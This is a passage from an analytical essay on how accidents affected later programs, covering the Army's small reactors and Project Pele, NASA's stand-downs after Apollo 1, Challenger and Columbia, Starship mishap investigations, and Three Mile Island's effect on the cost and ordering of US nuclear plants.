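The Army canceled the development program in 1965. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the Army's reactors in Greenland and elsewhere had worked well and seemed to cost less over their lifetimes than conventional plants. But they cost far more to build, and the Vietnam War was taking up the budget.

Existing plants ran for years after that. Atomic Insights' *Army Nuclear Power Plants* lists one at a Wyoming radar station and another in Antarctica, both started up in 1962. The *Sturgis*, a cargo ship converted to carry a reactor, supplied power to the Panama Canal Zone from 1968 to 1975. The program built nine reactors in all, and the last closed in 1976.

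The continued work on ML-1 and the later use of the *Sturgis* are better evidence that the SL-1 explosion did little harm to the program than the completion of the plants in Wyoming and Antarctica. Those plants must have been well under way at the time of the explosion, so the Army could finish them without deciding again to trust small reactors.

Two Army engineers attributed the end of the reactor program to a lack of need in their oral histories. General Dunn recalled in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Carroll H. Dunn* that he worked to close out the program because it no longer had a mission. The Army had proposed using the floating plant in Vietnam, but the American ambassador refused for political reasons. Graves said in the Corps' *Ernest Graves* that the plants had no economic justification.

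Atomic Insights, a newsletter that favors small reactors, argues that people misunderstood the causes of the SL-1 accident and that this slowed the development of small power stations. Its *Letter from the Editor* says new Army projects had essentially stopped by 1962 or 1963. It blames cheap oil and the Vietnam War, but adds that rival AEC programs may have competed for the Army's money. The editor also thought it would have been in character for Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's reactor program, to use the accident against the Army, but this is speculation.

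The timing gives the argument some support, though. Large numbers of American troops did not go to Vietnam until 1965, so the war explains the cancellation better than a slowdown two or three years earlier. Also, SL-1 was meant for the Distant Early Warning Line, but none of the nine reactors went there. The accident may also have weakened the case for a plant that a few soldiers could run unsupervised, since adding supervisors would have made it more expensive. Still, diesel was cheap and ML-1 did not work, which would probably have stopped the Army's plans for new reactors even without the accident.

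### The Army's return to small reactors

The military came back to small reactors in the 2020s. The Defense Department's Strategic Capabilities Office runs Project Pele, a reactor that travels in 20-foot shipping containers and should produce 1 to 5 megawatts of electricity. It uses gas cooling, as ML-1 did, but its fuel tolerates far more heat because the uranium is sealed inside tiny coated particles.

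When the department broke ground in Idaho in September 2024, it planned to test the reactor there in 2026, according to POWER Magazine's *Project Pele, DOD's HTGR Mobile Nuclear Microreactor, Breaks Ground*. BWXT, which is building the reactor, began making the core in July 2025, and a full load of fuel had reached Idaho by early December, according to Nuclear News' *Project Pele progress* (2025). BWXT (2026) now plans to ship the finished reactor during 2027, and it is expected to produce its first electricity in 2028, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Work begins on Pele microreactor core*. The project is a year or more behind schedule, though it has had no accident.

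The Army's larger effort is the Janus Program. In August 2026 the Army chose five companies, Antares, BWXT, General Atomics, Radiant and Westinghouse, and matched each with an Army base in the United States. The U.S. Army's *Army reaches agreement with private industry for nuclear micro-reactors* (2026) puts government funding at up to $2.2 billion through fiscal year 2031. Together with private money, the Army expects this to put more than 20 reactors on military sites. The companies will own and operate the reactors, and the government will pay them only when they reach agreed technical goals.

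Jeff Waksman, a senior Army official for installations and energy, described Janus as a successor to Pele and to the Energy Department's civilian test program. Patel (2026) reported in *Aalo Atomics' Test Reactor Reaches Criticality at INL* that a fourth reactor in that program had reached criticality by July 2026. Waksman wants reactors that the companies can also sell to civilian buyers and that deliver power reliably for years, which ML-1 never came close to doing.

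President Trump's Executive Order 14299 set September 2028 as the target for operating the first reactor on a military base. The Army will regulate that reactor, so the organization trying to meet the target date will also decide whether the reactor is safe to run. The AEC had a similar double role at SL-1, and it let the reactor run above its approved power level without asking the original reviewers.

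## Apollo 1, Challenger and Columbia: how long crewed spaceflight stopped

NASA has lost three crews in its spacecraft: on the launch pad in 1967, just after liftoff in 1986 and on the way home in 2003. After each accident, NASA launched no crews for between 20 and 32 months, then resumed. Like the Atomic Energy Commission at SL-1, NASA both ran the hardware and decided whether it was safe enough to use.

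### Apollo 1

On 27 January 1967, Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a countdown in the command module due to carry them on the first crewed Apollo flight a few weeks later. Technicians had sealed the cabin and filled it with pure oxygen at 16.7 pounds per square inch, slightly above the pressure outside. The cabin held plenty of materials that barely burn in air but burn fiercely in those conditions. At 6:31 p.m. the crew reported a fire.

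The Apollo 204 Review Board, which NASA set up on the day of the fire, never conclusively identified what ignited it. The Board thought the most likely cause was an electrical arc near the floor, where wiring ran close to the oxygen equipment. The cabin burst about 15 seconds after the first report of fire, and the astronauts died from breathing toxic gases. The hatch opened inward, so the rising pressure held it shut, and removing it took at least 90 seconds even without a fire. Nobody had classified the test as hazardous, so no fire or medical team was standing by.

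NASA's two earlier crewed programs, Mercury and Gemini, had used pure oxygen without a disaster. The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968) concluded that this record had made people complacent, even though NASA had paid for research on oxygen fires. NASA left out a fire extinguisher and a quick-opening hatch partly because it believed it had removed every source of ignition. It also worried that such a hatch might come open in space.

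The board found many signs of haste, though it did not list schedule pressure among its findings. When the contractor, North American Aviation, delivered the module, 113 significant engineering orders were outstanding. Some equipment in the cabin was not certified. NASA issued a 209-page revision of the test procedure the evening before the test, but the board concluded that this did not contribute to the fire. The test went ahead on an oral agreement, although nobody had signed the list of conditions to meet first.

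The best evidence that the schedule mattered came from NASA's own administrator, James Webb. He told the Senate committee that the redesigned capsule used some knowledge NASA already had at the time of the fire but "could not incorporate without major change in the whole schedule". His example was removing combustible material, which had fueled the fire.

A NASA task force had also sent North American a harsh review of the company's management in December 1965. NASA testified that the problems in the review had nothing to do with the fire. Senators Edward Brooke and Charles Percy pointed out that the module had been on the production line during the inspection, though they did not claim that the problems caused the fire.

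NASA moved all crewed flights to a newer version of the spacecraft, gave it a quick-opening hatch and strictly limited flammable materials inside. It also created a flight safety office independent of the people running the flights. Engineers never found the spark that started the fire, so they set fire to full-scale mock-ups to check that the new cabin resisted burning wherever a fire started. After these tests, NASA also switched to a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen for the cabin on the launch pad. The engineers who returned the Comet to service in March 1954 had no comparable test of their fixes.

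Apollo 7 launched with the next crew on 11 October 1968, 623 days after the fire. In May 1967 NASA expected a delay of only about a year, but the redesign was a much bigger job. The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences reported that the estimated cost of Apollo had risen by $472 million, or about 2 percent, largely because of the longer schedule. In January 1968 the committee thought a Moon landing before 1970 was still possible but less likely.

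Astronauts landed on the Moon in July 1969, within President Kennedy's deadline. The fire probably delayed the landing by much less than 20 months, because other parts of the program were also late and work on them continued. The Saturn V Moon rocket first flew in November 1967, without a crew, and the lunar module did not carry astronauts until March 1969. The exact delay is hard to estimate because the fire also led to changes in the lunar module.

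NASA still took some risks after the Apollo 1 fire. Two engines shut down early on the second Saturn V flight, also uncrewed, in April 1968. NASA worked out the causes and sent three men around the Moon on the next Saturn V that December.

### Challenger

The space shuttle, which first flew in 1981, was a winged orbiter that took off attached to a huge fuel tank and two solid-fuel boosters. The contractor Morton Thiokol made the boosters in segments and sealed the joints between them with pairs of rubber O-rings. At ignition, the pressure inside a booster forced each joint slightly open, and the rubber had to spring into the gap within a fraction of a second.

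On 28 January 1986, after a freezing night in Florida, the rubber O-rings in a joint of Challenger's right booster were too stiff to seal it properly. Hot gas escaped through the joint and burned into the fuel tank and the strut holding the booster to the tank. The vehicle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard.

According to *Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, Thiokol's engineers had discussed problems with the joints for years and warned Marshall the night before launch that the cold could cause a disaster. Thiokol first advised in writing against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the temperature of the seals on the coldest earlier launch, when gas had also leaked past them. Its managers then reversed the advice over the engineers' objections.

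The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) found that the officials who made the final decision did not know about the original advice against launching or the engineers' continuing opposition. No safety specialist took part in the call between Marshall and Thiokol because nobody thought to invite one.

The Rogers Commission devoted a chapter to schedule pressure. NASA had promised that the shuttle would make spaceflight routine and cheap, which required many flights a year. An early plan called for one flight a week, and in 1985 NASA was still projecting 24 a year by 1990. It flew nine missions in 1985, already too many for its staff and equipment. The commission doubted that NASA could have flown the 15 scheduled for 1986.

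Two outdated simulators could train crews for at most 12 to 15 flights a year, and spare parts were scarce. Some contract employees at the Kennedy Space Center worked 72 hours a week or more. Three weeks before the Challenger accident, another shuttle lost liquid oxygen less than five minutes before a planned liftoff, and fatigue was a major factor. Astronaut Henry Hartsfield testified that somebody would soon have had to postpone a launch because the crew wasn't trained.

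The commission was more careful in linking the schedule to the seals, writing that commitments to customers may occasionally have obscured engineering concerns. This is weaker than saying that the schedule caused the launch. NASA could have delayed that launch by a day or two with little harm. The schedule probably did more damage over the preceding years, by making it hard to stop flying and redesign the joint.

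### Normalization of deviance

The design of the booster joint did not allow for any damage to the O-rings. Engineers first found damage after the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. The orbiter had come back safely, so they studied the damage, decided the seal had enough margin left and kept flying. Later damage seemed acceptable if it resembled what they had seen before. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalization of deviance" for this habit of accepting a known fault because it has not yet caused a loss.

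A short run of successful flights is weak evidence that a vehicle is safe. If a fault destroys one flight in 50, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is 0.98 to the 24th power, or about 62 percent. Challenger was lost on the shuttle's 25th flight, so the 24 successes before it could easily have happened with a vehicle that dangerous.

Apollo 1 only partly fits the pattern. People took earlier successes as proof that the hazard of pure oxygen was under control, but pure oxygen was part of the approved design, so they weren't accepting a departure from it.

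As *Power to Explore* recounts, the Rogers Commission concluded that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous. Vaughan instead thought they had mostly followed their own procedures and believed the risk was acceptable. If she was right, punishing rule-breakers would not have helped much. An outside reviewer might have helped by comparing the seals with the original requirement instead of with the previous flight.

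NASA redesigned the joint, adding a third O-ring, a metal lip to stop it from opening, and heaters to keep the rubber warm. The shuttle flew again on 29 September 1988, 975 days after the accident.

### Columbia

Insulating foam had been falling off the shuttle's fuel tank since the first flight, although the design did not allow for it. It often chipped the orbiter's heat-resistant tiles, which technicians then repaired. In October 2002 a large piece came off near the struts that attached the orbiter to the tank and hit a booster. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces how managers had come to see foam loss as a maintenance problem instead of a threat to the flight.

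A piece of foam from the same area, weighing less than two pounds, struck Columbia's left wing 82 seconds after liftoff on 16 January 2003. The shuttle was climbing so fast that the foam hit at more than 500 miles per hour. When investigators fired a similar piece at a wing panel, it knocked a hole about 16 inches across. On 1 February, as Columbia re-entered the atmosphere, hot gas entered the wing and melted its aluminum structure. The orbiter broke up over Texas, and all seven astronauts died.

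This time the schedule pressure came from the International Space Station. NASA planned to launch Node 2, a connecting module that would complete the core of the American section, on 19 February 2004. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, that goal encouraged managers to keep flying after the foam strike in October. During Columbia's last flight, engineers worried about the wing, but managers believed foam could not seriously damage the orbiter and wanted to stay on schedule. The board also worked out a repair and a rescue that might have brought the crew home.

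*Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report Excerpts*, published by Space.com, describes managers under schedule pressure accepting parts that performed below specification because earlier flights had succeeded anyway. Vaughan, who wrote most of the board's chapter comparing the two shuttle accidents, also blamed what she called structural secrecy, in which warnings got lost between layers of the organization. According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history volume, she warned that NASA was still under the same economic and schedule pressure.

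The board made 29 recommendations, and NASA was to carry out 15 of them before flying again, according to Universe Today's *Columbia Accident Report Released*. NASA removed the foam from the area where the fatal piece had broken off, added cameras and gave crews a way to inspect the heat shield in orbit. Discovery took off on 26 July 2005, 906 days after the accident. The new cameras showed another large piece of foam coming off a different part of the tank. It missed the orbiter, but NASA stopped flights again until 4 July 2006, so only one shuttle mission flew in the 41 months after the accident.

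The second stop suggests that NASA had learned something, at least for a while. It stopped flying in 2005 after foam broke off the tank and hit nothing, although it had kept flying in 2002 after foam hit a booster. NASA's chief engineer and its top safety official still opposed the July 2006 launch because of other foam on the tank. Unlike the officials who launched Challenger, the administrator, Michael Griffin, knew about the objections. He overruled them, arguing that the crew could shelter on the space station if the orbiter was damaged.

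### Why flights resumed, and what did not come back

NASA owned the spacecraft, so it did not have to persuade airlines or other buyers to trust them again. Congress kept funding the agency and its contractors while no crews flew, whereas a private company might have run out of money. Presidents had committed the country to a Moon landing and later to a space station, and NASA had no other vehicle for much of that work. The money already spent also made cancellation look wasteful, although that is a poor reason to keep flying a dangerous vehicle.

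Three accidents at one agency can't show how much each of these reasons mattered, but the aftermath of Challenger suggests that the lack of a substitute was especially important. Commercial satellites could launch on expendable rockets without a crew. In August 1986 President Reagan took nearly all of them off the shuttle, and they did not return. The Air Force, which had ordered new Titan rockets as a backup before the accident, moved most of its satellites to expendable rockets afterward. Missions that needed astronauts or the shuttle's large cargo bay resumed in 1988.

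The Air Force also gave up its plan to launch shuttles from Vandenberg in California. It had spent billions of dollars on a launch site there and scheduled the first flight for 1986. After the Challenger accident it put the site in storage, and in 1989 it formally canceled the plan. The accident was not the only reason, because the site had technical problems and NASA now had three orbiters instead of four. The Air Force also had other ways to launch, so the money already spent did not save the project.

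NASA never flew more than eight shuttle missions in a year after Challenger. It had planned to fly 24, but the Rogers Commission showed that NASA was nowhere near able to do that even before the accident, so the difference should not be counted as an effect of it.

Columbia had a larger lasting effect. The board urged the country to replace the shuttle as soon as possible and recommended that NASA recertify it, down to its materials and components, before flying it beyond 2010. In January 2004 President George W. Bush announced that NASA would retire the shuttle after finishing the space station, which it planned to do by 2010. The last shuttle flight landed in July 2011.

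No astronauts launched from American soil again until SpaceX carried two to the station in May 2020. That gap of almost nine years was far longer than any of the stand-downs, but Columbia caused only part of it. The first replacement program ran late and over budget, and the government canceled it. The gap was also easier to tolerate because Russian Soyuz capsules could carry Americans to the station, as they had after Columbia.

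The Soviet Union stopped crewed flights for 18 months after the pilot of Soyuz 1 died in April 1967, and for 27 months after three men died on Soyuz 11 in June 1971. These halts were about as long as the American ones, although the Soviet government faced no public inquiry or congressional hearings. Much of the time probably went into redesigning and testing the spacecraft, which any country would have had to do.

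### Starship and failures without a crew

Failures of uncrewed test flights cause much shorter stops. SpaceX has been flying prototypes of Starship, a very large reusable rocket, since 2023. The FAA licenses these launches to protect people on the ground, at sea and in other aircraft. It does not certify Starship's design as it would an airliner's, so SpaceX can fly a prototype that may well explode if the risk to the public stays within set limits.

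The FAA can require a mishap investigation if a launch goes wrong in any of nine ways, including debris falling outside the planned area and the failure of a safety-critical system. SpaceX investigates its own rocket, while the FAA oversees the work and approves the final report. According to Spaceflight Now's *FAA requires SpaceX-led mishap investigation before resumption of Starship launches* (2026), SpaceX completed such investigations after its first four Starship flights and after Flights 7, 8 and 9.

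| Accident or mishap | Next flight | Days between |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 1, 27 January 1967 | 11 October 1968 | 623 |
| Challenger, 28 January 1986 | 29 September 1988 | 975 |
| Columbia, 1 February 2003 | 26 July 2005 | 906 |
| Shuttle foam loss, 26 July 2005 | 4 July 2006 | 343 |
| Starship Flight 7, 16 January 2025 | 6 March 2025 | 49 |
| Starship Flight 8, 6 March 2025 | 27 May 2025 | 82 |
| Starship Flight 9, 27 May 2025 | 26 August 2025 | 91 |
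| Starship Flight 12, 22 May 2026 | 24 July 2026 | 63 |

(The Apollo and shuttle rows count only flights with a crew.)

The FAA may have caused little of the delay after these Starship flights. It allowed Flight 8 to launch while the investigation of Flight 7 was still open. On Flight 12, the booster failed to relight all the engines it needed for its return and hit the Gulf hard. The FAA ordered an investigation five days later and closed it on 13 July (BNN Bloomberg, *U.S. agency closes Starship review ahead of SpaceX’s next test flight*, 2026). SpaceX then aborted a launch attempt on 16 July because of an engine problem and flew on 24 July.

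Gaps between Starship launches have been just as long after successful flights. Flight 13 was mostly successful, according to Spaceflight Now's *Super Heavy-Starship rocket chalks up mostly successful test flight* (2026), and the next launch came 66 days later, a gap three days longer than the one after Flight 12. The longest recent gap, 221 days, followed a successful flight in October 2025, while SpaceX was switching to a new version of the rocket. Starship first reached orbit on 28 September 2026, according to Scripps News' *SpaceX's supersized Starship launches into orbit for the first time* (2026).

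SpaceX could move quickly because nobody had died and it was already building more rockets, while NASA had only four shuttle orbiters. But the short stops don't prove the FAA was strict enough. Flights 7 and 8 both scattered debris across busy airspace. *We're Too Close to the Debris* (Vogell, Philip and Waldron, 2026) reports that after one of the explosions, an airliner with 283 passengers ran so low on fuel that its pilot declared an emergency and flew through a debris zone to reach an airport. Neither the FAA nor the transportation secretary tried to suspend SpaceX's license.

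The FAA later warned that rocket launches could "significantly reduce safety" for aircraft (Vogell and Philip, 2026, *Club Med, a Disney Cruise and an Exploding Starship*). The agency has refused to release records showing where the debris fell, and SpaceX plans up to 76 launches a year. Two explosions that hit no aircraft are weak evidence that the next one won't, just as 24 safe shuttle flights were weak evidence that the 25th would be safe. If debris brought down an airliner, the victims would never have agreed to take part in a rocket test, and launches would probably stop for much longer than 63 days.

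## Three Mile Island and the cost of American reactors

On 28 March 1979, part of the core melted in one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island, a plant near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. Utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors by then, so the accident can't have caused the drop in orders, although many people blame it for the end of reactor building in the United States. The accident did much more harm to projects already under construction.

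### How the core melted

At about four in the morning, pumps stopped feeding water to the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut itself down within seconds, but radioactive decay in the fuel kept producing heat. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to relieve it, then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, so the operators believed it had closed. Another instrument led them to think the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. Water escaped for more than two hours, and about half the core melted.

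The containment building kept in nearly all the radioactive material. *It's the Regulation, Stupid*, an essay from the Breakthrough Institute, which favors nuclear power, gives the NRC's dose figures. The two million or so people living within 50 miles received about 2 millirem on average, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. Someone who stood at the worst spot across the river for six days would have received less than 100 millirem, less than the natural background dose there in a year. Long-term studies found no detectable effect on public health.

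The reactor had a full operating license, so nobody had bypassed certification. According to the NRC's official history, regulators and the industry had assumed that the most likely cause of such an accident was a break in a large cooling pipe, and had paid little attention to small failures that operators might make worse. Similar malfunctions had already happened at other plants, but nobody had connected the reports and passed on the lesson. By contrast, De Havilland had no such warnings about the Comet before it entered service.

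### A short pause and a long list of requirements

President Carter appointed a commission led by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. Its report that October recommended delaying new licenses until further safety reviews were complete and emergency plans had been approved. It also recommended replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator, but Carter kept the five-member structure.

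The NRC had meanwhile stopped granting operating licenses to finished plants. It lifted the pause on fuel loading and low-power tests in February 1980 and issued the next full-power license that August. The pause in full-power licensing lasted about 17 months, shorter than any of the halts after NASA's three fatal accidents. Over the next nine years, the NRC gave full-power licenses to more than 40 other reactors.

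Most reactors that already had licenses kept running. The federal Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* shows that nuclear plants produced 9 percent less electricity in 1980 than in 1978. By 1982 output was above its 1978 level, and by 1990 it had doubled as more plants opened. The main exception was the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which was down for refueling on the day of the accident and did not get permission to restart until 1985. It closed in 2019, and Constellation is now working to restart it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

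The lasting burden came from new requirements, which the NRC gathered into an action plan in 1980. The agency set stricter standards for training and licensing operators, promoted the use of simulators and had utilities reassess their control rooms. It expanded its inspection program to put at least two resident inspectors at each site, and it responded to the lost warnings by creating an office to study reports from operating plants. The Breakthrough Institute counts hundreds of new regulations on subjects such as containment, fire protection and backup cooling. The accident did not cause all of these, since the fire rules, for example, grew out of a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama.

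According to the Innovation Reform Project (2026), the NRC also began to put safety at existing reactors ahead of licensing new ones, following directives from Congress and its own reviews, and the stricter operating standards frustrated the utilities. The public had also turned against expansion. In one survey, opponents of new reactors outnumbered supporters for the first time, although polls showed that people did not want to close the existing ones.

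### What a rule change does to a half-built plant

A backfit can cost many times the price of the new equipment. Suppose, using invented figures, that a utility has spent $1 billion on a half-built plant, with money borrowed at 12 percent, when a new rule requires it to move some safety cables farther apart. The new cable and its supports cost $5 million. Engineers have to redo the drawings and the calculations that depend on them. Crews then tear out finished cable, along with any pipes that are now in the way, and reinstall everything while inspectors check each step. This labor costs another $25 million. If the work delays the plant by six months, the utility also pays about $60 million more in interest. The total is $90 million, before counting the supervisors and guards who stay on site for the extra half year. If the rule had arrived while the plant was still being designed, the change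 might have cost close to $5 million.

Real construction sites wasted a lot of labor. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) cites interviews indicating that skilled workers were unproductive for 75 percent of their scheduled hours, as they waited for materials and tools or for another crew to get out of the way. In 1988, the federal database of reactor costs listed the growth of safety rules as a cause, along with rework, inflexible quality checks, changing designs and the resulting low morale. Better management would have saved some of those hours under any set of rules.

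The NRC's new rule on emergency planning required no change to the reactor, so its cost came almost entirely from delay. After the confusion around Three Mile Island, each utility had to produce a plan for evacuating everyone within ten miles, even for plants already under construction. The plans needed help from state and local officials, whom the NRC could not compel to cooperate.

At Seabrook in New Hampshire, the ten-mile zone crossed into Massachusetts. By the time the plant was complete, Governor Michael Dukakis of Massachusetts had decided not to cooperate, and his state argued that nobody could evacuate the crowded beaches nearby. In 1988 the NRC changed the rule to assume that officials would do their best in a real emergency, which let it accept a plan from the utility alone. Seabrook got its license in 1990, 17 years after its owners applied for a construction permit, at a cost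 of more than $6 billion. At 10 percent interest, each year that a finished $4 billion plant sits idle adds $400 million to its cost.

Three Mile Island was not the only cause of this delay. Dukakis refused largely because of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, but his refusal mattered because of the rule adopted after the 1979 accident. New York State used the same rule against the Shoreham plant on Long Island, and the utility eventually agreed not to operate the plant in return for concessions from the state. Regulators loosened the rule in 1988, too late to save Shoreham.

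### Orders had already collapsed

The accident can't explain a fall in orders that came before it. The EIA's yearly counts give this picture.

| Period | Reactors ordered | Orders canceled | Construction permits | Full-power licenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–74 | 143 | 16 | 59 | 41 |
| 1975–78 | 13 | 37 | 46 | 17 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 1980–84 | 0 | 54 | 0 | 19 |
| 1985–89 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 28 |
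| 1990–96 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Utilities ordered 42 reactors in 1973, the peak year, and two in 1978. *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power*, a study with cost data up to 1976, already described the industry's history as a "rags-to-riches-to-rags story".

In *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, Koomey and Hultman make the fullest case against blaming the accident. About 40 percent of all reactor cancellations came before 1979, and utilities eventually canceled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. The main reason for the cancellations was slower growth in demand. American electricity use grew by about 7 percent a year through the 1960s, and utilities planned for that to continue. After the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979, growth fell to around 3 percent.

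Utilities like to have 15 to 20 percent more capacity than they need at peak demand. They had 27 percent more in 1974 and 35 percent more in 1975, and the surplus stayed at 30 percent or above through 1984. A utility with that much spare capacity has little reason to order a plant that takes ten years to build. Interest rates reached about 20 percent around 1980, which hurt reactors more than other power plants because nearly all of a reactor's cost comes before it sells any electricity. A 1978 law also opened the market to independent power producers, so utilities were less sure that their customers would pay for an expensive mistake.

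Koomey and Hultman blame some of the trouble on haste. The industry moved on to larger reactors before it had learned from the previous ones, and utilities started building some plants with as little as 10 percent of the design complete. Those plants would probably have needed a lot of rework even under fixed rules. New rules were more disruptive because they arrived while builders were still designing the plants.

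*Nuclear Power in the USA*, by the World Nuclear Association, an industry group, attributes the lack of construction starts between 1977 and 2013 largely to cheaper gas plants and the record of delays. Gas matters more for the later years, because federal law restricted its use in new power plants until 1987.

### Costs at the plants caught half-built

*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) covers 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 percent of all those built in the world. It compares overnight costs, which exclude interest, as if each plant had been built overnight. American reactors that were under construction at the time of the accident and finished later had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants and took 2.2 times as long to build. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus suggest licensing, regulatory delay and backfits as likely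 reasons.

*Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, from Nordhaus's own Breakthrough Institute, goes much further and presents the jump in costs as the reason the country stopped building nuclear plants. The order figures show that the jump can't have been the original reason.

The 2.8 also overstates the accident's effect on the plants themselves, because grouping them by completion date partly sorts them by construction speed. A reactor started in 1970 and finished before the accident took at most about nine years to build, while one started the same year that had already fallen behind went into the later group. That group would therefore look slower and more expensive even if the accident had never happened. Costs were already rising steeply. According to the Cato Institute's *Would a Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy?*, they rose by 190 percent across the 48 reactors that began construction from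 1967 onward and were complete before the accident.

Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, revives the case for a large effect. He reads the 2.8 as the cost of physical rework and redesign because overnight cost excludes interest. But overnight cost also includes the supervisors, engineers and rented cranes that a site needs every month. A utility that slowed construction because it was short of money or customers would have paid more for those too. In the second part of his series, Pielke calls the NRC's power to order changes during construction the costliest single regulatory instrument of the period. He may well be right, but the 2.8 doesn't measure how much those orders added to the cost.

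Within weeks, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) replied to Lovering and colleagues in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*. They objected that the study used secret data, took French costs from a source that made them look too low, and left out interest. Lovering and colleagues had concluded that nuclear power has no inherent tendency to become more expensive, but in the study's own figures, the reply found falling costs in the modern era only in South Korea, where the numbers came from the state utility and nobody had audited them.

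The two sides disagree less about the accident itself than their tone suggests. Koomey and colleagues fully agree that Three Mile Island raised costs through new requirements, and add that the longer construction times also meant more interest, which the study ignored. Counting that interest makes the accident's effect on the cost of half-built plants larger.

The shortest construction times also point to a real effect on these plants. For reactors begun between 1966 and 1972, the shortest time stayed at around five years. According to Koomey and Hultman, it then rose for those begun in 1973, peaked for those begun in 1974 and fell again. Reactors from 1973 and 1974 would have been just far enough along in 1979 for new rules to force expensive rework, while utilities could still change the plans for later ones. Koomey and Hultman call this evidence suggestive but not conclusive. Few reactors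 from the last years were completed, and those may have been the best-run projects.

The other evidence is a drop in productivity. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that how much steel and concrete a nuclear construction worker installed per hour fell sharply between 1979 and 1980, the year after the accident. A drop that sudden is hard to explain by trends that had been building since 1973. Over the whole period they studied, productivity declined five or six times faster in nuclear construction than in American construction generally.

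### Two hundred missing reactors

Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, estimate that the accident cost the country about 200 reactors, which would have tripled its present fleet. They use a method called synthetic control. It takes other countries that build reactors, gives each a weight, and chooses the weights so that the weighted average follows the American reactor count as closely as possible before 1979. That average then stands in for a United States without the accident. The effect in year *t* is

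Y(US, t) − Σ w(j) × Y(j, t)

where Y is the number of reactors, j runs over the other countries and w(j) is the weight of each. In 2020 the real United States had 96 reactors and the synthetic one 284, a gap of 188.

The method can work well, but here the synthetic country is a poor match for the United States. In 1970 it had 49 reactors, while the United States had 78. Over the following decade it added 67 and the United States added 41, so it was already building faster before the accident. Part of the later gap continues a difference that existed by 1979.

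The choice of countries widens the gap further. Poberejsky and Gex exclude countries that cut back their own programs, such as Belgium, Spain and Sweden, arguing that they would contaminate the comparison. But those countries may have slowed for the same reasons as American utilities, including weak demand. The comparison then relies on countries that kept building, such as France, Japan and the Soviet Union, where the state owned or steered the electricity industry. France and Japan also had little coal or gas of their own, so they had stronger reasons to continue when demand slowed.

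Timing is another problem, because permits and completed reactors follow orders by several years. The collapse in orders after 1974 would therefore have reduced the reactor count in the 1980s even without the accident. Poberejsky and Gex answer that 94 reactors were under construction in 1979, which they take as a sign that investors had not suddenly lost interest. But almost all of those reactors must have been ordered in 1974 or earlier, because utilities placed only 13 orders afterward. The main text also doesn't report a common check on this method, which is to pretend that the accident happened in another country or year and see whether a similar gap appears.

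Poberejsky and Gex also state that nobody received a license for a new plant in the 30 years after the accident. This confuses construction permits with operating licenses. The NRC issued its last two construction permits of that era in 1979, and EIA's *Annual Energy Review 2011* shows no permit or combined license between then and the end of 2011. But 51 reactors received full-power operating licenses between 1980 and 1996. Their own study reports that 52 of the 94 reactors under construction eventually received operating licenses.

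The word "moratorium" is misleading even for construction permits, because the NRC received no new applications after 1978 and had only a few older ones still pending.

The study's most dramatic figures need even more caution. Poberejsky and Gex claim that nuclear power could have replaced nearly all fossil fuel in American electricity generation and prevented 2.3 million early deaths. They assume new reactors of about 4,000 megawatts, more than three times the size of today's, based on a past correlation between reactor size and the number of patents in one branch of nuclear technology. They concede they cannot show that the patents caused reactors to grow.

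They make a stronger point about cancellations. The 40 percent that came before 1979 were mostly plans on paper. Utilities had abandoned only three reactors during construction by then, but they abandoned 32 between 1980 and 1984. Giving up a plant is much harder after spending hundreds of millions of dollars on it, so conditions had clearly got worse. The new rules and interest rates near 20 percent would both make utilities more likely to abandon plants, and they arrived at almost the same time.

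### How far safety rules explain the rise in cost

Bernard Cohen thought the regulatory ratchet had been raising costs since well before the accident. In a chapter reproduced as *Costs of Nuclear Power Plants* (2012), he compares two plants built by the Philadelphia Electric Company. The reactors it completed at Peach Bottom in 1974 cost an average of $382 million each. The second reactor at Limerick, which he dates to 1988, cost $2.9 billion, or 7.6 times as much. Consumer prices rose about 2.4 times between those years, so the real cost roughly tripled. The comparison can't separate the effect of the ratchet from that of the accident, because Limerick was under construction both before and after the accident.

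Evidence from before 1979 supports him better. Pielke cites figures from the analyst Charles Komanoff, in which the number of official guides to acceptable reactor design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Some of the changes applied to plants already under construction, so builders had to tear out finished work. Benson (2022), in *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, adds that in the 1970s the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, applied new rules on emergency cooling even to reactors that already had licenses.

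In 1971, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a federal appeals court ruled that the commission itself had to assess each plant's environmental effects. Reactor licensing stopped for 18 months, the biggest interruption of the decade and slightly longer than the wait for the first full-power license after Three Mile Island. Benson found that construction permit reviews averaged 14 months before the ruling, 40 months for applications already under review when it came, and 33 months for later ones. Reviews were already getting longer in the late 1960s, so the ruling did not start the trend.

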